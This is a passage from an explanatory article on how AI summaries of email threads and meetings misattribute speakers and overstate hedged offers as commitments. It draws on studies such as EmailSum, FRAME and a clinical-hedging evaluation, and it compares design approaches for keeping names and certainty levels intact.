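In 2007, Carenini, Ng and Zhou introduced the *fragment quotation graph*, an early attempt to represent these links. It divides messages into fragments and uses quotation to connect a reply with the text it may be answering. They combined the graph with "clue words", which recur in connected fragments, to select important sentences for a summary. *A Survey on Dialogue Summarization* (Feng, Feng and Qin, 2021) reports that they tested the idea on 39 Enron threads. They aimed to choose sentences, so the work does not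 show how often a summary would connect an answer to the wrong proposal. Clue words also would not help with Marcus's reply, because "Agreed" has no word in common with either proposal.

Sometimes the thread doesn't show what a reply refers to. If Marcus had typed "Agreed" above both proposals, he might have meant both, or he might have stopped reading after the first. The safest summary would be "Marcus replied 'Agreed' to an email containing two proposals", which is clumsy, but Priya would at least know to ask him what he meant.

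### A later message that reverses an earlier one

On Monday, Lena writes to the team, "Go ahead with the new supplier." On Wednesday she writes, "Hold off on the supplier, legal has found a problem." Marcus, who hasn't seen the second message, replies to the first on Thursday. His email says "Great, I'll tell the team" and quotes Lena's approval underneath.

An accurate summary reports that Lena approved the supplier on Monday and withdrew her approval on Wednesday. The software must therefore date her quoted "Go ahead" to Monday, even though the email quoting it was sent on Thursday. If it uses Thursday's date, Lena seems to have changed her mind twice, and a model told to report the latest decision will report the approval instead of the withdrawal.

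Duplicate text adds to the risk if it isn't removed. Lena's approval appears twice in this short exchange, and would appear more often if others had replied to it, while her reversal appears only once. A model could treat the repetition as a sign that the approval still stands. The order of the text can also mislead a model, because many email programs put new text above the quotation, so reading a long email from top to bottom usually means reading the conversation backwards.

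The reversal may even be missing from the thread. If Lena changes the subject to "Supplier on hold", some mail programs will start a new thread even though her message's header still refers to the old one, EmailEngine warns. Google's *Managing Threads* also requires outside software to match the subject when adding a message to a Gmail thread, and to include the correct thread identifier and reply fields. A summary of the original thread could then report Lena's approval accurately but omit her reversal, leaving Priya with the wrong decision.

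### How accurately software finds quoted text

Repke and Krestel built Quagga, a neural network that sorts the lines of an email into copied headers and message bodies. A correctly identified header shows where one person's words end and another's begin. Quagga classified 98% of lines correctly on both Enron emails and mailing lists for Apache software projects.

Repke and Krestel's program was less accurate on emails from a source it hadn't been trained on. After training on Enron emails, it classified 94% of the Apache lines correctly, but after training on Apache emails, it classified only 86% of the Enron lines correctly. Most lines in an email are body text, so accuracy in their data effectively starts at 81%, as Repke and Krestel note, which makes the 86% less impressive. The accuracy of an older program, Jangada, fell further. Its developers reported at least 97% on newsgroup messages,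 but other researchers measured about 64% on Hotmail emails.

OKAPI, a later system that Jardim and colleagues built on a multilingual language model, narrowed the gap, reaching 98% and 97% in the same two tests on unfamiliar mail. They also trained it on English emails and tested it in three other languages. The table gives the share of each kind of line that OKAPI found.

| Language | Quoted text | Lines introducing a quotation | Headers copied into the body |
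|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Portuguese | 99% | 55% | 78% |
| Spanish | 99% | 97% | 77% |
| French | 99% | 97% | 58% |

OKAPI was excellent at recognising quoted text but much less reliable at recognising the header lines that are likely to name its author. Software with this pattern of errors would avoid attributing "I'm cancelling Thursday's demo" to Tom, who quoted it, but might fail to attribute it to Ana, who wrote it. Overall accuracy can stay high despite these errors because an email contains far more quoted lines than headers.

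Some evidence suggests that separating out quoted text improves later processing. Repke and Krestel cite a study by Lampert and colleagues in which removing quoted passages cut the errors of software that detects requests for action in email by 40%. That study concerned requests, and neither Repke and Krestel nor Jardim and colleagues summarised the emails they had sorted, so these results can't show how often a summary credits quoted text to the latest sender.

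Quagga and OKAPI are also small by current standards. A large language model that receives the whole email, with Ana's copied header intact, may correctly identify who wrote each part without a separate sorting step. But if the header is removed before the text reaches the model, any of these models would fail to identify Ana as the writer of the copied text.

### EmailSum and the sender's intention

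A summary can name the wrong person even when the author of each message is known. The clearest evidence comes from *EMAILSUM* (Zhang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2021), which trained and tested language models on 2,549 email threads with human-written summaries.

The original email collections did not record which messages belonged together, so the researchers had to rebuild the threads. They grouped emails by subject after removing "Re:" and "Fwd:", sorted them by time, and removed duplicates with the same sender and timestamp. If an email had no sender or recipient in common with the earlier ones, they ended the thread there. They kept threads of three to ten emails, each under 200 words. The average thread had 4.5 emails and 233 words in total, so the test was easier than working with many real inboxes.

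The models wrote fluent and relevant summaries, but they often made two kinds of error. One was missing the sender's intention. In one thread, Om circulated the minutes of a meeting in which Nihar had mentioned that the team spent about three weeks redefining some language. The model wrote that "Om tells Nihar that he spent 3 weeks redefining the language." It picked out the first detail in Om's email and missed that he was sending minutes. It also turned Nihar's remark into something Om told him.

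The other frequent error was confusing the sender with the receiver. Diana wrote to Nilesh that she had verified two software fixes, but the model summarized this as Nilesh telling Diana about the fixes. In the thread as Zhang and colleagues print it, Diana's name comes directly before her message, so the error was not a failure to separate quoted text.

The researchers did not count how often either error occurred. Three people rated the faithfulness of each summary in a sample of 100, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.04 for short summaries and 4.29 for long ones. The summary that credited Diana's work to Nilesh still received 3.3. These ratings suggest that most of the content was right, but a reader who needs to know who verified the fixes could not rely on them.

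Zhang and colleagues also tried a model that processed each email separately as well as the thread as a whole. Its long summaries shared slightly more words with the human summaries than the basic model's did, and its short summaries shared slightly fewer. But word overlap is a poor guide to whether processing emails separately helped, since "Nilesh tells Diana" and "Diana tells Nilesh" contain the same words. The models were based on T5, with 220 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and are far weaker than those in current products. EmailSum identifies errors worth testing for, but it doesn't show how often Gmail or Outlook makes them in 2026.

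### What Gmail and Outlook users can check

Microsoft's training material for Copilot in Outlook suggests summarising a long email to see what people have decided and what actions others on the thread have proposed. Both uses require the summary to name the right people. Microsoft's *Summarize an email thread with Copilot in Outlook* explains only that Copilot scans the thread for key points. Google's *Catch up on email threads with AI Overview conversation summaries* gives a similar account and warns that Google's AI model, Gemini, may produce inaccurate information. Neither document explains how the software handles quoted text, forwarded messages or answers typed between quoted lines.

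When Google (2025) introduced automatic summary cards in Gmail's mobile app, it said the cards would update to include later replies. This should help with a reversal like Lena's, as long as her second message stays in the same thread.

Outlook's summaries may include numbered citations that open the source email. The citations help readers find a decision in a long thread but are less useful for checking who made it. If Copilot's summary wrongly attributed the demo's cancellation to Tom, the citation would presumably open his forward, which has his name at the top and contains the words "I'm cancelling Thursday's demo." Unless Priya noticed the copied header in between, the email would seem to confirm the mistake.

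The same weakness can affect tests of AI systems. *WinSyn* (2026) presents a method for generating realistic workplace questions and answers. It instructs the model to match each answer to a single email and to find the evidence in the email's body, not just its subject line. The rule is sensible, but Tom's forward satisfies it because the cancellation is in the body of his email. A citation would need to point to the passage itself and give its author and date, in this case Ana on Tuesday at 16:40.

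## Writing the summary without swapping speakers or merging events

Even when a transcript labels every speaker correctly, a language model has to turn what people said to each other into an account for someone else. In conversation, "I" means whoever is talking, and "no" means little without the question before it. The summary has to replace "I" with a name and spell out what "no" meant, and the model can get either wrong.

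Researchers have found several of these errors by checking summaries against the original conversations. These checks show that the errors occur, but not what inside the model causes them. Other errors have a plausible explanation but little direct evidence. The two-line examples below are made up.

### Errors that researchers have found

A model that replaces "I" and "you" with names can swap the two people.

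> Call: Lena tells Tom, "I'll send you the contract once you've called me."  
> Summary: "Tom will send Lena the contract once she has called him."

In one example from the tests in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024), the second of two speakers said, "Please call me or send e-mail", and the summary attributed the request to the first. The EmailSum models made a similar error, crediting Diana's work to Nilesh.

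Short answers cause trouble because their meaning lies in an earlier turn.

> Call: Priya asks, "Does anyone object to the 14th?" and Lena answers, "No."  
> Summary: "Lena said no to the 14th."

In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, summarize 192 written chats between a person and an AI assistant. In many of the chats, the assistant asked a clarifying question and the person answered it, but the summary put the answer before the question. This does little harm in a chat about what to watch on television, but in a meeting with several open questions, a reader could easily connect the answer to the wrong one.

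Models also connect facts that don't belong together, which is how merged context can arise within a single conversation.

> Call: Tom says the migration needs legal approval, and later Marcus says the demo needs a new date.  
> Summary: "The demo needs legal approval."

Ramnath and colleagues call this "wrong linking". In their example, an assistant suggests one programme on Netflix and others on Peacock, another streaming service, but the summary puts the Netflix programme on Peacock. Every item in the false sentence comes from the chat, so a reader who searches the transcript for "Peacock" or the programme's title will find it. In the summaries they checked, wrong links and swapped speakers occurred mostly in the middle.

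The false summary of Priya's call confused the person who said something with the person who passed it on, by naming Marcus as the one cancelling Ana's demo. There is stronger evidence that models leave out the person who passed something on than that they confuse the two. Ramnath and colleagues found that 20.8% of the summaries they checked presented something a speaker had said as fact. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) describes the same problem in answers to questions about documents, where a senator's opinion at a hearing became an uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok. A summary with this fault would read "Ana might cancel Thursday's demo", which names the right person but doesn't tell Priya that the news is second-hand. Ramnath and colleagues consider such a sentence acceptable when little depends on it.

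Sarcasm can reverse what someone meant.

> Call: Tom says, "Oh great, another migration. Just what I wanted."  
> Summary: "Tom welcomed the new migration."

In one of the chats that Ferracane and colleagues examined, Alyssa mocked the singer Fergie's performance of the national anthem, saying, "The best part is that she acts like she nailed it." The summary said that Alyssa liked the performance. *CADS* (2024), a review of research on dialogue summaries, attributes such errors to models taking remarks literally. *Sarc7* (2025) cites earlier work in which language models were generally poor at classifying sarcasm, though classifying a remark is a different task from summarising a meeting. AI notetakers may have even more trouble with sarcasm because a transcript does not record a speaker's tone of voice.

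### Plausible explanations with less evidence

People say "mm-hm" to agree, but also to show that they are listening.

> Call: Priya says, "So we'll drop the Friday call." Lena says, "Mm-hm", and nobody else speaks.  
> Summary: "The team agreed to drop the Friday call."

A model could easily make this mistake, and treating Tom and Marcus's silence as agreement is even harder to justify. But neither Ferracane and colleagues nor Ramnath and colleagues had a category for false agreement, so their results can't show how often it happens.

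An assistant that can search several meetings might also merge them.

> Calls: Lena approves the demo budget on Monday, and Tom asks for a migration budget on Thursday.  
> Summary: "Lena approved the migration budget."

The wrong links within single chats make merged meetings likely enough to test for. Merging would also be harder to catch, because someone who attended only Thursday's call could not rule out that Lena had approved the budget on Monday. Ramnath and colleagues' summaries covered one chat each, so they don't show how often models merge meetings.

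Long transcripts may add another source of error if the software summarises them in parts and then joins the parts.

The partial summaries read "Lena raised legal concerns about the migration" and "There was an offer to look at it next week." The final summary combines these into "Lena offered to look at the migration next week."

Tom made the offer, but his name dropped out in the first round. A model can't recover it from the partial summaries alone, which mention only Lena. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeated merging can amplify a model's hallucinations. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "snowball effect", in which a model mixes up names or relations in a conversation and then draws further false inferences from its mistakes. Neither paper shows specifically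 that a missing name causes a model to supply a wrong one.

### Circumstantial inference in the 2024 study

Ferracane and colleagues tested whether large language models summarize dialogue more faithfully than earlier, smaller models trained specifically for the task. They used GPT-4 (June 2023 version) and Alpaca-13B, a much smaller open model. Each received a dialogue and a one-line request for a summary, with no examples. The dialogues came from SAMSum, a collection of messenger chats that linguists invented, and DialogSum, which contains everyday spoken conversations.

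Two professional fact-checkers marked the shortest passages in each summary that contradicted the dialogue or had no support in it. Their agreement was 67% on a measure that compares which passages two people mark. One author, a linguist, then sorted the marked passages by type of error.

About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one error. That was lower than the rate for any of the older models, but far higher than the under 5% that earlier research found for GPT-3's summaries of news articles.

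The researchers introduced the term *circumstantial inference* for a conclusion a model draws from indirect evidence in a conversation. In their main example, Greg tells Betsy he has to work late and asks her to pick up Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary described Johnny as "their son". He probably is, but neither Greg nor Betsy says so, and he could be a nephew or a grandson. In another example, Cameron calls Peyton "Honey", and the summary described Peyton as Cameron's daughter, although people also say "honey" to a partner.

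Circumstantial inferences made up roughly 38% of the two large models' errors, but 1% of those by BART, the most accurate of the older models. The older models made cruder mistakes. More than half were logical errors, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced "not", compared with 17% for the large models.

The contrast with BART may be somewhat exaggerated. The fact-checkers marked only the large models' summaries, while the BART errors came from earlier studies with other annotators and instructions. If those annotators didn't mark plausible guesses as errors, the 1% would not include them. Still, the gap is so wide that I would be surprised if the difference in annotators explained all of it.

 

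The same study found that errors about who or what a passage refers to were about as common in both groups, but differed in kind. In BART's summaries, 95% of these errors involved a pronoun or noun that pointed to the wrong thing, and 5% credited a statement to the wrong source. Among the large models' errors of this type, 58% were misattributions. These percentages are shares of one type of error, not of all summaries.

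Ferracane and colleagues argue that a circumstantial inference can be reasonable in casual conversation, where people leave out what they both know, but that it matters more when a summary infers from talk about blood sugar that a patient has diabetes. Work meetings contain both kinds of inference. If Lena says she would rather wait for legal, the summary line "Legal is reviewing the migration" may be a harmless guess, but it could also lead Priya to postpone the work for a review that nobody has requested.

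### What newer models do

In *Reasoning or Not?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same two collections to compare models that reason step by step before answering with similar models that answer directly. Their main measures included ROUGE-1, which scores how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. On SAMSum, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 45.1 and GPT-4o scored 47.0. On DialogSum, the scores were 38.0 and 40.8. Reasoning models from DeepSeek and Alibaba also scored lower than their counterparts.

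The researchers got similar results on QMSum, a collection of long meetings. Their overall QMSum scores are identical to the scores for committee meetings, which looks like a copying error, but the separate results for academic and product meetings show the same pattern.

As with EmailSum, scores based on shared words are a poor measure of misattribution. A reasoning model could name people more accurately and still score lower because its wording differs from the human summary. The results are a reason not to assume that reasoning solves the problem, but they don't show that it makes misattribution worse.

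Ramnath and colleagues did have people check for errors. They found at least one hallucination, meaning content the chat did not support, in 70.3% of the Llama summaries. About 24% put turns in the wrong order, swapped speakers or did both. The annotators used a longer and stricter list of errors on different chats, so the 70.3% is not evidence that models have become worse since GPT-4's 23%. The chats had only two participants, labelled "Human" and "Assistant", who are probably easier to tell apart than six colleagues.

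Neither study tested a model released in 2026 or repeated the 2024 error count on the same dialogues, so they don't show whether circumstantial inference has become rarer.

### One pass or chunk and merge

The simplest design gives the model the whole transcript at once. The alternative, *chunk and merge*, divides the text, summarises each part and then summarises the summaries. Developers adopted it largely because early models could not take in long texts, but that limit is now less of a problem for meetings. QMSum transcripts average about 9,000 tokens, according to Jin and colleagues, while the Llama 3.1 models that Ou and Lapata tested accept 128,000.

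Ou and Lapata worked with much longer texts, namely books and court files of more than 100,000 tokens. They tried keeping source sentences next to the partial summaries during merging so the model could consult the original wording. They also tried merging the source sentences alone. For one novel, they split each of the 70-billion-parameter model's summaries into separate claims and checked them against the book.

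| Method | Correct | Contradicted by the book | Not in the book |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One pass | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Chunk and merge | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Chunk and merge, with citations | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Merge summaries with source sentences beside them | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Merge source sentences only | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

Keeping the source sentences beside the summaries gave better results, but the results cover only one book. The percentages are consistent with 13 correct claims out of 22 for ordinary merging and 16 out of 22 with source sentences, so the difference may be only three claims.

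A larger automatic test gives the method some support. It covered 194 books and scored summaries by comparing their facts with those in an expert's summary. One pass scored 35.2, ordinary merging 42.2, and merging with source sentences 45.6. One pass was at a disadvantage because the average book exceeded the model's input limit, so the researchers had to cut off the end. An hour-long meeting would not have that problem. If a transcript fits, one pass at least keeps Tom's offer and his name in the same input, and this evidence gives little reason to split the transcript.

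### Notes for each speaker first

In another design, the model writes separate notes on each person, then combines the notes into a summary. For Priya's call, the notes might record that Tom offered to look at the migration if Lena agreed, that Lena would rather wait for legal, and that Marcus reported what Ana had told him. With Lena's position recorded separately, the model should be less likely to write "with Lena's agreement" in the summary.

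*Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) includes a prompt of this kind. It asks for one short sentence per speaker, based only on that speaker's own words and not on the context. The system uses these summaries to help people spot wrong speaker labels, not to make the final summary more faithful.

The rule against using context would also cause trouble with short answers. If Lena only says "No", her notes make no sense without Priya's question. A better version would let the model read the whole conversation but record only what each person said or meant.

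*He Said, She Said* (2022) proposes a related step, rewriting every turn in the third person before summarising. "I'll send you the contract" becomes "Lena will send Tom the contract" while the model still has the speaker's name beside the sentence. According to the paper, this should make summarising easier because the sentences depend less on one another. The model could still swap speakers during the rewriting, but software or a person could check for this by comparing each rewritten sentence with its original.

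### Extracting evidence before writing

Software can first collect the statements that the summary will rely on, instead of organising notes by person. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces FRAME, a system that extracts facts, selects the relevant ones, arranges them in an outline and writes the summary from the outline. Each fact consists of a claim and the minimum context needed to understand it. For Marcus's remark, the claim could be that Ana might cancel Thursday's demo, and the context would be that Marcus was reporting what she had told him.

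The researchers compared FRAME, running on GPT-4o, with a single GPT-4o prompt. Another language model scored the summaries for the severity of their errors. The median hallucination score fell from 3 to 1 on QMSum and from 4 to 1 on FAME, a collection of simulated meetings. For coreference errors, which are mistakes about whom or what a name or pronoun refers to, both methods had a median of 0. FRAME therefore reduced unsupported content, as judged by the scoring model, but the comparison gives no evidence that it names people more accurately.

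Separating the steps seems to matter more than checking the extracted facts. Only 8 of 150 facts needed revision, and removing the check caused no measurable loss with GPT-4o. But when the researchers combined extraction with relevance scoring, the hallucination score rose to 5.

Some of FRAME's design choices could create new errors about who approved or offered what. Its instructions filter out "OK" and "Mm-hmm" as filler, which prevents the model from mistaking a listening noise for consent but could also delete Lena's actual approval. They filter out hedged statements too, so an offer like Tom's might disappear. FRAME also combines facts that overlap in meaning, so if Tom and Marcus each offer to look at the migration, the combined fact would need to keep both names.

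Direct quotations avoid some of the rewording, but they also need names. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) describes a system that answered a question about a former member of Destiny's Child by stringing together interview quotations. The answer began "I never left Destiny's Child" and never identified the speaker, LaTavia Roberson. As with Tom's forwarded email, the software needs to keep the person's name with their words.

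### Leaving an actor unnamed

Sometimes an accurate transcript still leaves it unclear who a speaker meant. Suppose Priya mentions both Ana and Lena, and Marcus then says, "She might cancel the demo." The summary could read, "Marcus said that a colleague, either Ana or Lena, might cancel the demo." FRAME's rule is to remove any point that the extracted facts don't support. This avoids naming the wrong person but could leave Priya unaware that the demo is at risk.

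Neither Kirstein and colleagues nor Ou and Lapata tested an instruction to leave the person unnamed, so the case for it rests on reasoning. It can help only if the model detects that "she" is ambiguous, and a model that turns Johnny into "their son" may well choose Ana without detecting the ambiguity. The wording also matters if the software will merge the summary with others. "There was talk of cancelling the demo" could lead the software to add a name at the next step, whereas "Marcus did not make clear who might cancel" shows that the name is missing.

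## Reporting proposals, decisions and commitments at the strength they were stated

A summary can name the right person and still overstate what he said, as when Tom's offer on Priya's call became "Tom will do the migration next week." The summary left out his *hedges*, which are words or phrases that weaken a statement or make it conditional, such as "maybe", "I could" or "if legal agrees". Without them, Priya can't tell whether Tom offered to do the migration or promised to.

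### What counts as a commitment

A *commitment* is a statement that one will do something. Philosophers call this a speech act because making the statement changes something. Once Lena says, "I'll send the contract on Monday," her colleagues can hold her to it. Nobody else can make that commitment for her, and a request binds nobody until the recipient accepts it. *A mechanism for discovering semantic relationships among agent communication protocols* (2024) applies the same principle to messages between computer programs. When program A requests the time from program B, B becomes committed to answering only if it accepts the request. So if Priya asks Tom for the figures and the conversation moves on before he replies, Tom has not committed to providing them.

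A meeting summary has to keep eight statuses apart: commitments and the seven defined here. An *idea* is a possibility somebody raises without offering to act on it. A *question* asks for information, while a *request* asks someone to do something, although people often phrase requests as questions. A *conditional offer* becomes a commitment only if its condition holds. A *provisional agreement* accepts a proposal but still depends on something, such as a colleague's availability. A *decision* settles a matter for the group, and an *objection* is a reason or preference against a proposal.

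A decision doesn't always give someone a task. *Detecting and Summarizing Action Items in Multi-Party Dialogue* (Purver, Dowding and colleagues, 2007) defines action items as public commitments to perform a task, which excludes general decisions about strategy and decisions to do nothing. Statements of ability aren't commitments to perform a task either. *Empty Commitments* (2026), which looks for promises in AI assistants' replies, classifies "I can help you set reminders" as a statement of ability.

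Some researchers accept that one person can commit another. In *Requests and Commitments in Email are More Complex Than You Think*, Lampert, Dale and Paris discuss an email whose sender writes that his assistant, Shirley Crenshaw, will send an updated version of his bio. They count this as a commitment for Shirley, and also as a request to her if she is one of the recipients. This suits their aim of highlighting anything in an email that might need action, and in practice a manager's word may well oblige an assistant. But a task list that shows Shirley as having agreed is wrong until she does.

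The table gives constructed examples of each status and of a withdrawal, with a false version that a summary might contain.

| Utterance | Correct status | Typical false rendering | Lost cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom: "I could look at the migration next week, if Lena's happy with that." | Conditional offer | "Tom will do the migration next week." | "could", "look at" and "if" |
| Lena: "I'd rather wait for legal." | Objection | "Lena agreed, pending legal review." | "I'd rather wait" |
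| Marcus: "We might try a shorter demo." | Idea | "The team will shorten the demo." | "might try" |
| Priya: "Do we still need the Friday call?" | Question | "Priya wants to drop the Friday call." | The question form |
| Priya: "Tom, can you send me the figures by Friday?" Nobody answers. | Request | "Tom will send the figures by Friday." | Tom's silence |
| Marcus: "The 14th works for me, as long as Ana can make it." | Provisional agreement | "Marcus confirmed the 14th." | "as long as" |
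| Lena: "I'll send the contract on Monday." | Commitment | "Lena suggested sending the contract." | "I'll" |
| Priya, after everyone has agreed: "OK, so the demo moves to the 14th." | Decision | "Priya proposed the 14th." | The agreement before it |
| Marcus, having promised to book a room: "I can't book it after all." | Withdrawal | "Marcus will book a room." | The later remark |

The false versions of Lena's promise and Priya's decision understate what happened, which can also do harm. If Tom reads that Lena only suggested sending the contract, he may ask someone else to do it. Published checklists cover some of these errors. The one by Ramnath and colleagues includes exaggeration and questions rewritten as statements, and *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a check for tentative or conditional claims presented as definite.

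### How a task list strengthens a statement

Tom's remark seems to supply everything an action item needs, with the migration as the task, Tom as the assignee and next week as the date. But an action item has no field for "if Lena's happy with that", so software can fill in every field and still record a promise Tom didn't make. Lena's objection contains no task or date, so it is left off the list. Task lists also favour short commands such as "Look at migration", which omit the word "could".

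The instruction to the model may also be loose. *OSynth* (2026), a test of how well AI systems understand meetings, instructs models from OpenAI and Google to "Extract all action items mentioned in the meeting." Taken literally, that could include a task that somebody mentioned but nobody took on.

Leaving out everything conditional would be no better. *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction* (2026) includes conditional monitoring instructions among the tasks that software should find in hospital discharge notes. A patient who has to ring the ward if her temperature rises needs to know both the condition and the action.

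Software can also miss a later withdrawal, especially if it reads the conversation in small windows, as Asthana and colleagues' system did for its highlights. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests AI agents that have made a promise in a group chat. The promise may be cancelled directly, implicitly or through someone else, and one or twenty steps of unrelated messages follow before the agent must act. When the agent checks with the person it made the promise to, she may reply that it still stands. Similarly, if Marcus tells Tom, "Lena says don't bother with the figures," but Tom promised them to Priya, she may still expect them. A summary should therefore record both the withdrawal and who withdrew the task.

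An overstated promise can affect the summaries of later meetings. In some *OSynth* tests, the model that summarises a meeting also receives the system's own summaries and action items from earlier meetings. If a notetaker with this design wrongly recorded "Tom will do the migration" on Monday, it could include that line as background for Thursday's summary, where it would look like an established fact.

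Commitments that people build over several turns are also hard to extract, because the task and the agreement to do it can appear in different turns. In an example from Purver and colleagues, one speaker begins, "Well maybe by uh Tuesday you could", and continues in later turns with "revise the uh" and "send it around". A third person supplies the word "proposal". The person being asked to do the work says, "Mmm Tuesday let's see," and eventually, "OK sure sounds good." The final turn contains the commitment but not the task, and the turns that describe the task are only suggestions. Even a careful reader could doubt whether the person agreed to the Tuesday deadline.

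### Hedges lost from medical notes

The most direct recent measurement of lost hedges comes from medicine. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) used fixed rules to find 9,184 places in 1,200 clinical documents where the writer had marked how certain something was. They sorted these into five levels, from a clear denial ("no evidence of pneumonia") through "likely" and "possible" to something the doctor only wanted to rule out. Three language models then summarised the documents for another clinician.

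Each model wrote summaries with a plain instruction and with a guarded one, which also told it to add nothing and to preserve uncertain or hedged statements. The table covers only the conditions and findings that the summary still mentioned. "Made definite" means the summary dropped the wording that showed how certain an item was and stated it as fact.

| Model | Same level, plain | Same level, guarded | Made definite, plain | Made definite, guarded |
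|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.3% | 62.5% | 41.9% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% | 62.5% | 38.1% | 23.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.4% | 56.2% | 37.9% | 29.3% |

The errors overwhelmingly overstated certainty. With the plain instruction, the summaries made around 40% of the surviving items definite and only about 2% less certain than in the source. The guarded instruction helped a good deal, but the summaries still turned roughly a quarter of the items into facts.

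Du and colleagues also tested whether a model could recognise a hedge when asked. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short passages and told it to quote the words that signalled the level of certainty, then name the level. It chose the right level 78.4% of the time. They infer that models can often recognise uncertainty but don't prioritise preserving it when they compress a text. That is plausible, but the tests used different texts as well as different instructions. The recognition test used short passages, with equal numbers from each level, while the summaries covered whole documents, some thousands of words long.

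The percentages are only a rough guide. About a third of the 9,184 items were clear denials, so the rates don't describe hedges alone. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that the rules had extracted 82% of the items correctly. Doctors also hedge with a fairly standard vocabulary, while a colleague's "could" in a meeting may express doubt, an offer or a polite request. The tendency to make tentative statements definite probably carries over to meetings, but not necessarily at the same 40% rate.

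### What a stricter threshold gains and misses

Software that detects commitments often scores each candidate statement and lists those above a threshold. *Precision* is the share of listed items that are real commitments, and *recall* is the share of real commitments that are listed. In the following hypothetical example, ten people each make one real commitment in a meeting, and the software scores candidates from 0 to 1.

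| Threshold | Items listed | Real | False | Real ones missed | Precision | Recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 9 ÷ 14 = 64% | 9 ÷ 10 = 90% |
| 0.8 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 6 ÷ 7 = 86% | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |

Raising the threshold removes four false items, including Tom's conditional offer and Priya's unanswered request for the figures, but it also removes three real ones. One is a colleague's "Yep, leave it with me", a firm promise that the software scored low because it names no task.

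The better threshold depends on where the items appear. Lampert and colleagues favoured recall because they were highlighting commitments inside an email, where the reader can see the surrounding text and ignore a mistake. They point out that a separate task list, which removes statements from their context, may call for a different selection. A false item on such a list is harder to recognise and has a colleague's name beside it, which is a good reason to prefer the stricter setting there. Missed promises still matter, but the people who made them may remember them without the list.

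### Earlier systems, and how far people agree

Researchers studied these problems long before notetakers used large language models, and they soon found that people disagree about the right answers. They usually measure agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Purver and colleagues cite an earlier project in which the kappa for marking utterances about action items was as low as 0.36.

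Annotators agreed more often when the researchers had them mark separately whether an utterance described a task, gave a time, assigned an owner or expressed agreement. Kappa rose to between 0.64 and 0.78. Across 18 research meetings, only 1.4% of utterances belonged to any of these classes. The researchers then trained one classifier for each class and another to find passages where the classes occurred together. On meetings divided into 30-second windows, this system had a precision of 31% and a recall of 51%. A simpler classifier that made one yes-or-no judgement about each utterance had a precision of 23% and a recall of 65%, so looking for the classes together reduced false alarms but missed more real discussions.

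Fernández, Frampton and colleagues applied the idea to decisions in *Modelling and Detecting Decisions in Multi-party Dialogue* (2008). They marked utterances that raised an issue, proposed the eventual decision, restated it or agreed with it. In one of their examples, a design team discusses whether a product powered by kinetic energy needs a backup. Someone proposes doing without one, others say "Yeah", and a few turns later somebody confirms, "Okay, fully kinetic energy." A system that processed only the proposal would have no evidence that the group had accepted it.

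The two annotators agreed reasonably well, with kappas from 0.63 to 0.73 on two shared meetings. But another team that labeled the same 17 meetings had marked only about 12% of the utterances that Fernández and colleagues marked. Much of the low overlap came from different definitions. The other team had worked from summaries of the meetings, where a bare "Yeah" is unlikely to appear. Fernández and colleagues say the teams also sometimes disagreed about where people had made a decision.

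Lampert and colleagues had three people mark commitments in messages from the Enron email collection. In a first experiment, with guidelines much like those of earlier studies, their agreement (kappa) was 0.54. In the next, which used different messages and gave explicit guidance on conditional and indirect statements, it was 0.74. Agreement on requests rose only from 0.78 to 0.80, so the guidance seems to have helped mainly with commitments. Some cases still required judgement. "Let me know if you have any questions" can be a real offer of help or just a polite way to end an email, and a promise that the sender merely reports may or may not still bind the person who made it.

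Their definition covers any "offer or promise", so Tom's conditional offer would get the same label as Lena's promise to send the contract. A classifier trained on such labels could score perfectly and still not show Priya which of the two she can count on.

The commitment classifier in *Smart To-Do* (2020), a system that writes to-do items from email, had better results, with a precision of 86% and a recall of 84%. But promises made up 28% of the 9,076 labelled sentences, and precision falls when promises are rarer. If promises also made up 28% of the test sentences, the same classifier would have a precision of about 45% on mail in which only 5% of sentences were promises, because there would be many more ordinary sentences to mistake for promises.

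Meeting data stayed scarce. *Meeting Action Item Detection with Regularized Context Modeling* (2023) reports only 381 action items in 101 meetings of AMI, a standard English collection, and only 18 labelled meetings in another. It adds a Chinese collection of 424 meetings, but the labels mark only whether each sentence contains an action item, so they can't show whether software distinguishes an offer from a promise.

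### Checking for false commitments in customer support

Airbnb's routine checks include a question about false promises. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the company that writes short notes while support staff deal with a customer by phone, chat or email. Staff who take over a case rely on those notes to know what a colleague has promised.

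An *LLM judge*, a large language model that scores another system's output, compares the notes with the conversation. It first checks whether the notes include the promises that staff made. The instructions for this question exclude anything staff completed during the conversation, and offers that became unnecessary because the problem was solved. In a second question, labelled "fake_commitment", the judge checks whether the notes correctly interpret any promise they report. Separating the two questions is sensible because a summary can include every real promise and still add a false one. The judge must answer yes or no, explain its answer in at most 50 words and give a confidence score.

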